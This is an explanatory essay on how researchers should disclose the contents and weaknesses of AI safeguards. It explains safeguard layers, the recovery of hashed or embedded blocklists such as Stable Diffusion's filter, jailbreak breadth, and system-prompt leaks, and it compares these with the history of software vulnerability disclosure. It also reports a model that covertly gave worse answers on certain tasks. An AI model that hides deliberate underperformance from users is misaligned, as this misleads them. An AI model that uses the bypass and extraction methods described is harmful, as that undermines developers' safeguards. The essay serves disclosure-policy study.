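# Disclosure norms for the contents and weaknesses of AI safeguards

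## What AI safeguards are made of and what can be disclosed about them

An AI safeguard is any measure that stops an AI system from giving outputs its developer has ruled out, such as instructions for making a weapon. Developers seldom publish their safeguards in full, so outside researchers probe them. Sometimes a researcher recovers a list of forbidden words that the developer meant to keep hidden, or finds a way to phrase requests that gets past the safeguard. The researcher then has to decide whom to tell, how much and when. Publishing immediately informs the people who rely on the system, but also those who want to misuse it. Reporting privately to the developer avoids this, but everyone else has to wait for the developer to act. Disclosure norms are the conventions that guide this choice. They remain unsettled in AI, partly because "safeguard" covers several different mechanisms, and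 researchers can learn different things about each.

### The layers a request passes through

Developers stack several safeguards because each of them sometimes fails. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this "defense in depth" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The arrangement varies by product, but a request typically reaches the layers in roughly the following order.

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's text. Developers can change it quickly, without retraining the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document issued with a new Claude model, reports that when tests found worse answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic addressed the problem largely by editing the system prompt. Because the prompt is ordinary text in the model's input, users can sometimes get the model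 to repeat it. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and does not count techniques for revealing them as a security risk.

A blocklist is a fixed list of words, names or addresses that triggers a block. Conventional software around the model checks incoming and outgoing text against the list. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot came with a coded list of 1,170 words, according to NYU's *Banned*. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released to the public in 2022, had a similar safeguard that compared each finished image with 17 fixed concepts and blacked out any image too close to one of them. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out this design from the public code because it was undocumented. Anyone who has the file can in principle read exactly what such a list covers. If the list stays on the developer's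 server, outsiders can only try words and see which ones are blocked.

A guard model, which developers often call a safety classifier, is a separate AI model that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds one. Staff write a "constitution", plain-language rules that sort content into permitted kinds, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes sample requests and answers for each category. The developers create more samples by translating and paraphrasing these and by adding known evasion techniques, then train the guard models on the result. One guard model checks the user's input. Another checks the answer while the main model is still writing it. After each token (a word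 or part of a word), it estimates from the text so far the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set threshold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design that needs less computation, in which a small detector monitors the main model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger guard model that checks the question and answer together.

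Outsiders can read the rules when the developer publishes them. Sharma and colleagues did so in an appendix, though they left out "certain details to preserve system security". But the rules only specify what the guard model should block, so outsiders, and to a large extent the developer, have to test the model to find out what it actually blocks.

The main model has also learned in training to decline dangerous requests. This tendency is spread through the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so there is no list to extract, and outsiders learn about it by sending requests and observing the responses. On its own, it can be weak protection. In automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, a model without guard models refused 14% of attempts to get around its safeguards; with them, it refused more than 95%. The added safeguards can therefore matter a great deal. Anthropic's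 Claude Fable 5, which it sells to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which it at first gave only to vetted partners, have the same weights but differ in their added safeguards.

In the last layer, the developer searches stored data for patterns of misuse after conversations end. Users of Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for this purpose, according to Natural20's *Mythos 5 just got released*. Outsiders can read that condition, but they have little chance of discovering what the monitoring looks for, because a detection need not change anything the user sees.

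Inferring a safeguard from a model's behaviour also fails when the developer disguises the block. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that covertly made its answers worse when people tried to use it to develop rival frontier models. The original system card, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, listed methods such as modifying the prompt and steering the model's internal activity, and put the share of traffic affected at about 0.03%. A user could have mistaken such an answer for the best the model could do. Researchers learned of the practice only because Anthropic had described it in one paragraph of a 319-page document. They protested, and within about a day the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

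### Why hashing hides a list poorly

A developer who ships a blocklist inside public software may still want to hide the words on it. The Stable Diffusion team told Rando and colleagues that it had obscured its blocked concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. A common way to hide the words is to use a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to run a good hash function backwards.

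Suppose a developer wants to block the invented word "florbin" and stores only its hash in the filter's file. The filter hashes each word a user types and looks for the result in the file. A researcher with a copy of the file can hash a long list of likely words and check for matches. If "florbin" is on the list, its hash will match the one in the file, revealing the blocked word without reversing the hash.

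Ed Felten, then chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, explained on the FTC's blog in 2012 why hashed Social Security numbers can be recovered by trying every possibility. There are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and a laptop could hash them all in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. By 2024 FTC staff put the time at seconds. An invented word is harder to recover than most real entries, because no dictionary contains it, but it is still not hard. There are 26⁷, or about 8 billion, strings of seven lower-case letters, only eight times the number of possible Social Security numbers. Hashing each word together with a secret key protects it as long as the key stays secret, as Felten added in the discussion under the post. But a filter that runs on the user's own machine needs the key to work, so the key has to be shipped with the list.

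Stable Diffusion's concepts were encoded differently. OpenAI's CLIP model, which gives similar numbers to texts and images with similar meanings, had turned each concept into a long list of numbers. Guess-and-compare worked on these too. Rando and colleagues tried a list of likely words and recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, with near-perfect matches for the other two. They later learned that a plain-text list was already online, in a repository that the filter's documentation didn't point to, and it confirmed their result. A coded list of ordinary words in a public file is in practice close to a public list, so a researcher who decodes one saves other people some work but probably gives them nothing that a determined person couldn't get.

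### Contents, weaknesses and outputs

A publication about a safeguard may reveal its contents (what it blocks), a weakness (a way it fails to block what it should), or the harmful output the researcher obtained through the weakness. People often call all three "the vulnerability", although they carry different risks.

All 17 concepts on the Stable Diffusion list concerned sex or nudity, and none concerned violence or gore. Companies that had built the filter into their own products had no documentation of this, and once they knew, they could add a filter of their own. Publishing the list gave little help to malicious users, who could already get violent images by asking for them. Secrecy had not protected the part of the filter that did work either, because the technique that Rando and colleagues found for getting sexual images past it did not depend on knowing the list. Publishing a safeguard's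 contents is not always so harmless. Whatever a list omits is a gap, and the omissions from a better-maintained list might be new to an attacker.

The risk of disclosing a weakness depends heavily on whether it has been fixed. During a test of Anthropic's guard models, one participant seemed to have defeated them completely. Sharma and colleagues traced the success to an error in the surrounding software, which kept delivering up to 128 tokens after a guard model had flagged the answer. Anyone who hears of an error like that can exploit it until engineers fix it, after which the description is no longer useful to an attacker. Many weaknesses in AI safeguards are harder to fix completely. Anthropic notes that developers can generally find and patch ordinary software flaws more easily than they can deal with prompts that bypass a model's safeguards.

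A harmful output can stay dangerous after the developer has repaired the safeguard, because the danger can depend almost entirely on what the rest of the world already knows. In a draft scale for rating such incidents, Anthropic imagines someone manipulating a model into finding Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used logging software, in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. Publishing that output would have revealed the flaw, and no change to the model could have undone that. The same output from a present-day model would not help an attacker, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it.

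### How far a jailbreak reaches, and what it costs to stop one

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that reliably works for the vast majority of queries in a given domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. In effect, it turns the model into one without safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour and little else.

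Breadth matters because an untrained person carrying out a complicated process, such as making a chemical weapon, needs correct answers at many successive steps and cannot tell when an answer is wrong. Sharma and colleagues therefore invited 405 people to try to extract answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, no report answered all ten questions at even half the detail of an unrestricted model, and by a stricter standard, nobody answered more than six. Participants did extract some harmful information, so a system can resist universal jailbreaks and still leak harmful answers. Anthropic later acknowledged that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reported flaws, had produced one universal jailbreak of this first generation of guard models. Testers of the newer design had found none after 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts,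 though they found one high-risk vulnerability.

A jailbreak's breadth is a poorer guide to its severity when a single answer is enough to cause harm. Anthropic's draft scale therefore lets assessors raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable jailbreak if it has revealed something like a new critical flaw in widely used software.

Every guard model misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones, which are called false positives. Developers could stop more jailbreaks by making a given model's threshold stricter, which reduces misses but increases false positives. Anthropic deliberately sets its thresholds to block some requests that are probably innocent, and calls this band the "safety margin". It classes jailbreaks that get no further than this margin as minor.

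The share of harmless queries that safeguards block varies widely. The 2025 guard models raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, or about one query in 260. The newer design lowered the rate to 0.05%, or one in 2,000, during a month of real traffic. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and people asking about their lab results got answers from a less capable model. Anthropic then revised the written rules to allow harmless uses and retrained the guard model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests, while virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. More precise rules can therefore ease the trade-off between stopping harmful queries and allowing harmless ones in a way that adjusting the threshold alone cannot. The revision took weeks, though, so a developer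 who has just received a jailbreak report may well widen the safety margin first.

False positives can also be arbitrary in ways that only outside testing reveals. When Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts, but it blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden.

### Four ways to handle a find

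The names for the researcher's options come mostly from software security. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* gives the standard definitions. CERT/CC is the oldest organisation that mediates between people who find software flaws and the companies responsible for them.

Full disclosure means publishing all details at once, without waiting for a fix. The developer typically gets less than a day's notice, or none. Supporters believe users are better off knowing and can then demand action.

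In coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports privately to the developer and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline, and the period before publication is called the embargo. If the two sides cannot agree on a date, the process may end in full disclosure. CERT/CC considers coordination the best balance of the interests involved, and it finds the older label "responsible disclosure" too vague. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk. Attackers may find the same flaw independently, and each additional party that knows about it makes a leak more likely.

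Tiered access means publishing a summary and giving the full details only to vetted people. The most similar option in CERT/CC's list is limited disclosure, in which the researcher holds back technical details to slow attackers down while the developer prepares and distributes a fix. Tiered access doesn't have to end with a fix, and it lets some outsiders check the claim in the meantime. Withholding means telling the public nothing about the finding, sometimes because the researcher thinks it is too dangerous and sometimes because a non-disclosure agreement requires it.

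Researchers don't have to handle every part of a finding in the same way. Rando and colleagues shared their results with the Stable Diffusion team and with the people who had built the model into Hugging Face, a platform for distributing AI models. Their paper contains the recovered list, a general account of the bypass, and links to sample images behind a content warning. They could instead have published the list, sent the bypass to the developers under an embargo, and withheld the images.

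## How software security settled on private reports with a deadline

People who find flaws in other people's software have argued for decades over whether to publish them, report them privately or keep quiet, and the underlying dispute is older than computers. Many now report flaws privately and publish them after a fixed period, a practice they adopted after other arrangements had failed.

### The lock controversy of 1851

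In 1851 Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American representing the lock-makers Day & Newell in Britain, picked two locks that the public had long believed unpickable. He opened the first, made by Chubb, in under half an hour. The second took him 51 hours over 16 days. Its maker, Bramah, had displayed it in the shop window for decades beside an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Hobbs put pressure on the bolt and moved the lock's levers one at a time until each reached its notch. The *Illustrated London News* explained his methods and printed drawings of his tools. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015) recounts that other journalists withheld the details for fear of instructing burglars. *The Times* worried that the wrong people would develop a taste for lock-picking.

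Hobbs then provided material for a short book, *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), and corrected its proofs. In it, he and Dodd replied that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than any book could teach them. Secrecy therefore kept only honest buyers ignorant. They compared this to the exposure of adulterated milk, which had taught milkmen nothing new but had made customers more careful.

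Churchill's evidence supports their conclusion better than their reasoning. Hobbs's technique seems to have been new to Britain, so burglars probably did not know it already. But there is little sign that they used it once it was public. George Price, a safe-maker, made many enquiries and found no case of a thief picking a good modern lock. The gang behind a famous bullion robbery in 1855 copied the keys, and burglars in the City of London in 1865 hammered wedges into the frame of a safe until the door gave way. Lock-makers did add guards and false notches to defeat Hobbs's method, though Churchill thinks the contests also led them to neglect the safes themselves. Publication did less harm than *The Times* feared and less good than Hobbs promised, mainly because burglars had easier ways in. This offers little reassurance about software, where one person can write an attack that thousands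 of others can run without Hobbs's skill.

### Private reports without a deadline

The first organised system for reporting software flaws was private and set no fixed date for publication. In late 1988 a self-replicating program, the Morris worm, got into many research and defence computers on the early internet. Within weeks DARPA (1988), the Pentagon's research agency, announced a Computer Emergency Response Team, whose coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University is now called CERT/CC. DARPA wanted the team to reach experts, affected users and officials quickly in an emergency, and to give researchers a central point for identifying and repairing flaws.

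By 1994, subscribers to Bugtraq, a mailing list for discussing security flaws in detail, were complaining about how CERT handled reports of flaws. In *Pro Disclosure*, a thread on the list, Vixie (1994) defended CERT, arguing that reaching vendors before everybody knew about a flaw was a useful service. In Vixie's account, attackers usually found a flaw and used it until somebody noticed and told CERT. CERT then told the software's vendors, some of whom made a patch while others ignored the report. Finally, CERT announced that the flaw existed, without giving details, and pointed to the patches and workarounds.

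Corey (1994) agreed with another subscriber that the announcements left out what readers needed. Many systems descended from the same old code, and people running a version that CERT had not listed could not tell whether they were at risk. According to a message that Simmons (1994) quoted with approval, widespread repair typically came years after a flaw was discovered, it was irresponsible to hide a flaw from system administrators once many attackers were using it, and people had started Bugtraq for that reason. These views came from subscribers to a list devoted to publishing flaws, but Vixie, who took the other side, conceded that some vendors did nothing.

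Bugtraq's answer was full disclosure. USENIX (1999), an association of computing professionals, published the argument that if one person has found a flaw, somebody else probably has or soon will, so users are better off knowing about it even when they cannot get a patch. According to USENIX, some researchers also posted working exploit code, a program that uses the flaw to break in, to prod vendors who had been slow to respond. Full disclosure ended the waiting, but vendors who would have acted on a private report lost the chance to do so.

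### A clock for replies and a clock for repairs

In June 2000 a researcher who used the name rain forest puppy posted written rules to Bugtraq. In *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*, rain forest puppy (2000) explained that vendors had been protesting that they "were never given a chance", or appealing to an unwritten standard of advance notice. A revised version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000), followed in October after readers sent more than 400 suggestions.

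RFPolicy gave the vendor five working days to reply to a report, after which the researcher should publish if no reply had come. A vendor who did reply could take longer over the patch, but had to send a progress report at least every five working days, and the researcher was free to publish if the reports stopped. Because these deadlines applied only to communication, a vendor who kept sending reports could in principle keep a flaw private for a very long time. Rain forest puppy discouraged researchers from asking for money, which could look like extortion, and suggested public credit as the reward. The policy also rejected announcing a problem without its details. Rain forest puppy thought this had proved futile because other researchers could then find the flaw and might not follow the same rules.

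From 9 October 2000, CERT/CC stopped waiting indefinitely for patches and undertook to publish each reported flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had fixed it (CERT/CC, 2000). It would publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, and later if the repair meant changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. One reason for the deadline was that people who found flaws often felt they had to go public to force the vendor to act when they had no dependable route to publication. CERT/CC thought 45 days was already demanding for a large organisation. It still refused to distribute exploit code, because in its experience such code helped far fewer people than attackers harmed with it.

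### Microsoft's objection and the standards that followed

In 2001 vendors gained better evidence against full disclosure. By Microsoft's account, several worms (programs that spread from machine to machine on their own) caused billions of dollars of damage. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, pointed out in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) that all of them exploited flaws for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and that some reused published code down to the file names. He called publishing such instructions "information anarchy". He wanted researchers to report flaws privately, wait for the patch, and then publish which products were affected, what damage an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves. He argued that an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the attack works.

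The copied file names are good evidence that published code helped the people who wrote the worms. But Culp also acknowledged that vendors had released patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, and that few people had installed them. Reporting to the vendor first would therefore not have stopped these worms. Leaving out the exploit code might have slowed them, and so might making patches easier to install. In the trade press, eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes. Some hackers went much further than Culp. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a movement called anti.security.is that opposed all publication of unknown flaws and accused security companies of profiting from fear.

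The next proposals put duties on vendors as well as researchers. Christey (2002), in *it's all about timing*, explained that a draft process for "responsible disclosure" took much from RFPolicy but added matching recommendations for vendors, such as replying within a set time. Two voluntary international standards later covered the vendor's side in more detail. ISO/IEC 30111, first published in 2013, covers how vendors investigate reports and produce fixes internally. ISO/IEC 29147, from 2014, covers how they communicate with outsiders, from receiving reports to issuing public advisories. Neither standard gives researchers a fixed date on which they may publish, so researchers continued to set their own.

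### How the 90-day rule works

The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Before adopting it, the team's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019).

Under Project Zero's rule, a vendor has 90 days to fix a flaw after the researcher sends it a detailed technical description. If the vendor releases a fix in time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days later, so that users have time to install it. A vendor that is nearly finished at day 90 can get a 14-day grace period if it commits to releasing the fix within that time. The grace period overlaps with the 30 days for installation, so the details still come out by day 120. If no fix is that close, Project Zero publishes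 on day 90. If the vendor declines to fix the flaw, Project Zero makes its report public and treats the flaw as an ordinary bug that anyone may discuss. Vendors get seven days to fix flaws that attackers are already using.

By July 2025, Google had extended the deadline in only 10 of about 2,100 cases. These included Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in many computer processors, which it kept private for 216 days. Project Zero defends publishing without a fix partly on the grounds that this is rare, happening in under 5% of cases by its own count. It also argues that each report typically describes only one component of an attack, and that anyone able to complete the rest could probably have found another way in.

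The team has revised the rule several times. It added the grace period in 2015, after awkward cases such as a vendor's monthly update falling two days after the deadline. In 2021 it added the 30 days for installing patches, which ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* described as a cushion for businesses.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the vendor, the product and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that a company that makes a chip or its software may have a fix ready long before device makers that use the chip pass the fix on to users. With an early announcement, device makers know to ask for the fix, and the public can see who is late. On 3 November 2026 Project Zero listed six flaws from that year's reports as unfixed past their deadlines,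 and five of them were in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

### Shorter deadlines in 2026

A 90-day embargo makes sense if a flaw is likely to stay secret for most of that time. AI has made this less likely. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced a new Project Zero policy on 13 November, arguing that language models help attackers find and exploit flaws faster and make it more likely that several people will discover the same one. Attackers can also use the models to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Silvanovich therefore no longer sees a use for the 30 days allowed for installing patches, and thinks they can put users at risk by creating a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero will cut its 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire,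 2026).

Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search for flaws in other people's software, is moving faster. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) came out three days after Silvanovich's post and shortened the deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for the rest. The policy, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, applies the new limits to flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. A maintainer (a person who looks after an open-source project) can ask for 14 more days if work on the fix is progressing. If the maintainer has not answered after 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator. Flaws already under attack have a seven-day limit, which can be extended by another seven.

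The reason for the change is again that AI makes rediscovery more likely, according to Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). But Anthropic and Silvanovich disagree about what should happen after a patch. Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45 according to the Chinese news report *AI找漏洞太快* (IT之家, 2026). The wait is meant to give users time to install the patch before attackers have the details. If Silvanovich is right, capable attackers will already have the details, and the delay mostly keeps defenders uninformed.

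Faster discovery also gives maintainers more to repair in the shorter time. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. The backlog is large, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to maintainers, since some reports were only days old and more than 3,000 were sent without an independent check and may include false alarms. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes the maintainer Jeremy Stanley, who in April described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people searching code with language models. Stanley added that maintainers were using similar tools to write fixes. Anthropic promises to seek agreement on a pace before sending a project many reports, and to include a candidate patch where it has one.

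Deadlines put pressure on vendors only if the researcher enforces them, and Anthropic has been slow to do so. In mid-2026 the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic had not published after the 90-day deadline passed. According to IT之家, Anthropic has since given maintainers 30 more days for overdue high-severity and critical flaws, and plans to start publishing the unfixed ones on 1 January 2027.

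Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, sometimes before telling the maintainer, so that anyone can later check the released details against the hash. The hash doesn't reveal the finding, because a full technical description, unlike a single word on a blocklist, is too long to guess.

### What the deadline takes for granted

A disclosure deadline works best when the researcher can identify one vendor, both sides can agree that a definite flaw exists, and the vendor can make a patch that users will install. Ordinary software does not always meet these conditions. Device makers are slow to pass on fixes from their suppliers, and in 2001 users left patches uninstalled for months. AI safeguards may fail to meet the conditions in other ways.

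When one company runs a chatbot on its own servers, the vendor is obvious. But a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and other firms had built Stable Diffusion's image filter into their own products, so a report to one developer can leave many affected people uninformed. Nobody has a complete list of the people running copies of an open-weight model, because anyone can download its files.

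It can also be unclear whether a report describes a flaw. A vendor can usually reproduce a memory error in a program and agree that it should not happen, but one successful jailbreak of a guard model may fall within the error rate that the developer has accepted. If a developer deliberately chose every word on a recovered blocklist, there is nothing to fix, and a deadline for a fix has no obvious meaning.

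Installing a patch is often easier for AI than for other software. A developer who hosts the model can change its safeguards for every user at once, and attackers get no patch file to study. However, developers cannot update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Making a complete patch is harder for AI, because blocking one form of a jailbreak may leave variants that still work, and stricter thresholds bring more false positives. A jailbreak prompt may also work as soon as somebody pastes it in, whereas Project Zero can say that attackers need to do much more work to turn its reports into attacks.

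Anthropic's 30-day limit covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, and a separate policy governs what outsiders report to Anthropic about its own systems. The limit therefore does not settle how software disclosure norms apply to AI safeguards.

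## The case for publishing everything

Supporters of full disclosure say that a weakness endangers people whether or not anyone has written about it, and that companies reliably fix it only once the public knows. In 2007 the security technologist Bruce Schneier defended this view in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, arguing that public scrutiny improves security and secrecy makes everyone less safe. He was writing about ordinary software, but thought the same was true of airport security and counterterrorism.

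Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous tester, is a prominent practitioner of full disclosure in AI who posts jailbreaks and system prompts soon after a model comes out. Academic defenders of openness are more cautious. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) urge AI developers to learn from computer security, where hiding how a system works is poorly regarded, but they add that security researchers generally prefer to disclose an attack in stages. The arguments for openness differ in what they justify publishing, so each needs to be assessed separately.

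### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if an enemy stole it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "The enemy knows the system being used". Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a design slows attackers down, since they first have to work out how the system operates. But they object to relying on secrecy, because designers who do so tend to think their system is safer than it is, and outsiders who cannot see the design cannot help to improve it.

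Cipher designers satisfy the principle by relying on a secret key, which is a randomly chosen number. They can then publish everything else. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and with a good cipher an attacker can't learn from a wrong guess how close it was. If a key leaks, its owner can pick another.

A guard model has a boundary between the requests it blocks and those it allows, rather than a key. An attacker needs only one harmful request that the model allows, and each response reveals a little about where the boundary lies. A four-digit combination lock can take 10,000 tries to open, but 40 are enough if it clicks whenever one digit is right. Hobbs opened the Chubb lock in a similar way, by testing its levers one at a time.

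Anthropic has described how it trains guard models but keeps the weights private. Those weights make a poor key because an attacker doesn't need to learn them, and replacing them means retraining. A new guard model trained on the same rules may well make many of the same mistakes, so an old jailbreak could still work.

Even so, keeping the weights private gives more protection than Kerckhoffs would have wanted a designer to count on. Attackers who had the weights could test millions of requests on their own machines unnoticed. Otherwise, they have to send every attempt to the developer, who can log it and close the account. The American think tank CNAS (2026) explains that closed models such as Fable 5 were hard to jailbreak because attackers had no access to their internals. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, developed a method that works without that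 access. Secrecy had given the developers useful time, but they could not have known how long it would last.

The principle still holds as advice to designers, who should assume that attackers will learn how a safeguard works and what it is meant to block, and should test whether it holds up anyway. Anthropic follows this advice to a considerable extent. In July 2026 it published a detailed list of the cybersecurity tasks that Fable 5's guard models should and should not block, from writing ransomware to routine debugging.

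A closed system can satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires only that a system stay secure if the enemy learns its design. Some critics read more into it. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) contends that language models violate the principle unless an organisation builds them itself and fully understands them. The principle also doesn't oblige a researcher to publish a working jailbreak. Kerckhoffs wanted systems that could survive theft, but that doesn't justify stealing them, and Hall and colleagues say plainly that openness does not require disclosing every detail. The principle supports publishing a safeguard's design and rules much better than it supports publishing a specific way past them.

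### Leaked and published system prompts

Kerckhoffs's principle fits system prompts well, because developers cannot keep them secret for long. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three leading models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, leaked every secret placed in their prompts when they had only their default safety settings. Instructions to guard the secret also eventually failed against an attacker that adapted to each reply. The paper advises developers to keep secrets out of prompts and to enforce security limits in conventional software outside the model. A developer who does this loses little when a prompt leaks, and Anthropic already publishes its prompts.

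People still collect leaked prompts, partly because the official versions leave things out. Pliny keeps a public collection on GitHub. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within about a day Pliny had posted what was supposedly its full system prompt. AlphaSignal's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents* counted 1,585 lines and found them of practical use to developers, because most of the text concerned tools. This suggested that the model was better suited to long jobs with files and software than to short questions.

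The file also described when the model should refuse and when another model should take over, so it may have slightly helped people looking for jailbreaks. Anthropic did not confirm that the file was genuine. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* warns that unofficial copies can be incomplete, altered, out of date or mixed with text from other products.

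Pliny did the same with the next two versions. The file for Fable 5.1 appeared within hours of the model's release in September and ran to more than 270,000 characters, according to Penligent's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak*. The one for Fable 5.2 in November had 953,659, while the prompt that Anthropic published the same day had 31,881, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026). This comparison exaggerates how much Anthropic was hiding, because Pliny took the file from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and about a third of it only defines the 128 tools that the model can use. But some 196,000 characters deal with behaviour, memory and safety, six times the length of the official prompt.

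According to 凤凰网, the November file states that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model's ability to optimise kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, during training, and it tells the model to doubt its own judgement on such tasks. If the file is genuine, customers who pay for that kind of work have good reason to want to know this, and it is hard to see how the information could help someone build a weapon. The case for publishing system prompts is therefore strong. The main risk is that readers will trust a file that nobody has authenticated.

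### Companies act when embarrassed

Schneier argues that companies have little economic reason to fix software flaws, because the flaws harm users much more than they harm the company. Companies therefore treat a flaw mainly as a public relations problem, and users who want it fixed have to make that problem worse. In his account, companies at first ignored private reports. When researchers then announced that flaws existed without giving details, companies dismissed the flaws as "theoretical" until somebody used one in an attack. Companies began fixing flaws only when researchers published the full details.

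The economics may be worse for AI safeguards, because people harmed by an attack planned with help from a jailbroken model may never have been customers of the model's developer. They cannot take their business elsewhere, so bad publicity is one of the few pressures on the developer.

Publicity sometimes works fast. Anthropic dropped its covert limits on Fable 5 within about a day of researchers' protests. But reversing that policy took only a decision, whereas a jailbreak needs a technical repair. In April 2025 CERT/CC published a note on a jailbreak called Inception, which worked on chatbots from eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* article, a researcher who had reported it to Anthropic was told that it was resolved. Shortly before the company's stock-market flotation in November 2026,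 the researcher tried the same prompts on Claude, and they worked. The researcher also complains that Anthropic did not answer further reports.

Supporters of full disclosure can cite this as a private report that failed, though one case can't settle the matter. The jailbreak had also been public in outline for a year and a half, with Anthropic named, and the embarrassment had not led to a lasting fix either. Supporters could reply that CERT/CC described the method only in general terms, and that companies have always found such announcements easy to ignore.

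Schneier also narrows his conclusion by conceding that it is a good idea to give the vendor a head start, as long as the researcher can credibly threaten to publish. The Shostack + Friends blog post *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006) had already argued against him that the threat of disclosure, and of its effect on customers, forces vendors to act. If so, the argument from embarrassment supports a firm deadline at least as well as it supports publishing on the first day.

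### Who else needs to know

A researcher who had reported Inception only to Anthropic would have left seven other companies uninformed, along with every business that had built a product on one of their models. Schneier's complaint that secrecy stops people from assessing their own risk applies to all of them. A business that learns a safeguard is unreliable can, for instance, keep its chatbot away from sensitive work.

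Individual users can do less, because they can't repair a model that runs on somebody else's servers, and knowing about a jailbreak doesn't protect them from a stranger who uses it. The people who can act mostly need to know which products are affected and what kinds of request get through. CERT/CC's note listed the products and described the weakness in general terms, which is probably enough for most of these people. A developer who wants to check its own model for the same weakness needs the actual prompts, but a researcher can send those privately. The argument therefore supports telling the public early that a weakness exists more strongly than it supports publishing the means of using it.

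### Claims that nobody can check

A day after posting the Fable 5 prompt, Pliny claimed to have jailbroken the model. The evidence was screenshots that seemed to show useful answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny said the answers came from prompting with several AI agents working together.

Anthropic rejected the claim in a statement reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not got past the separate guard models that protect against the most serious dangers. It also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Fable 5 passes sensitive requests to an older, less capable model, so a tester could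 perhaps mistake one model's answer for the other's.

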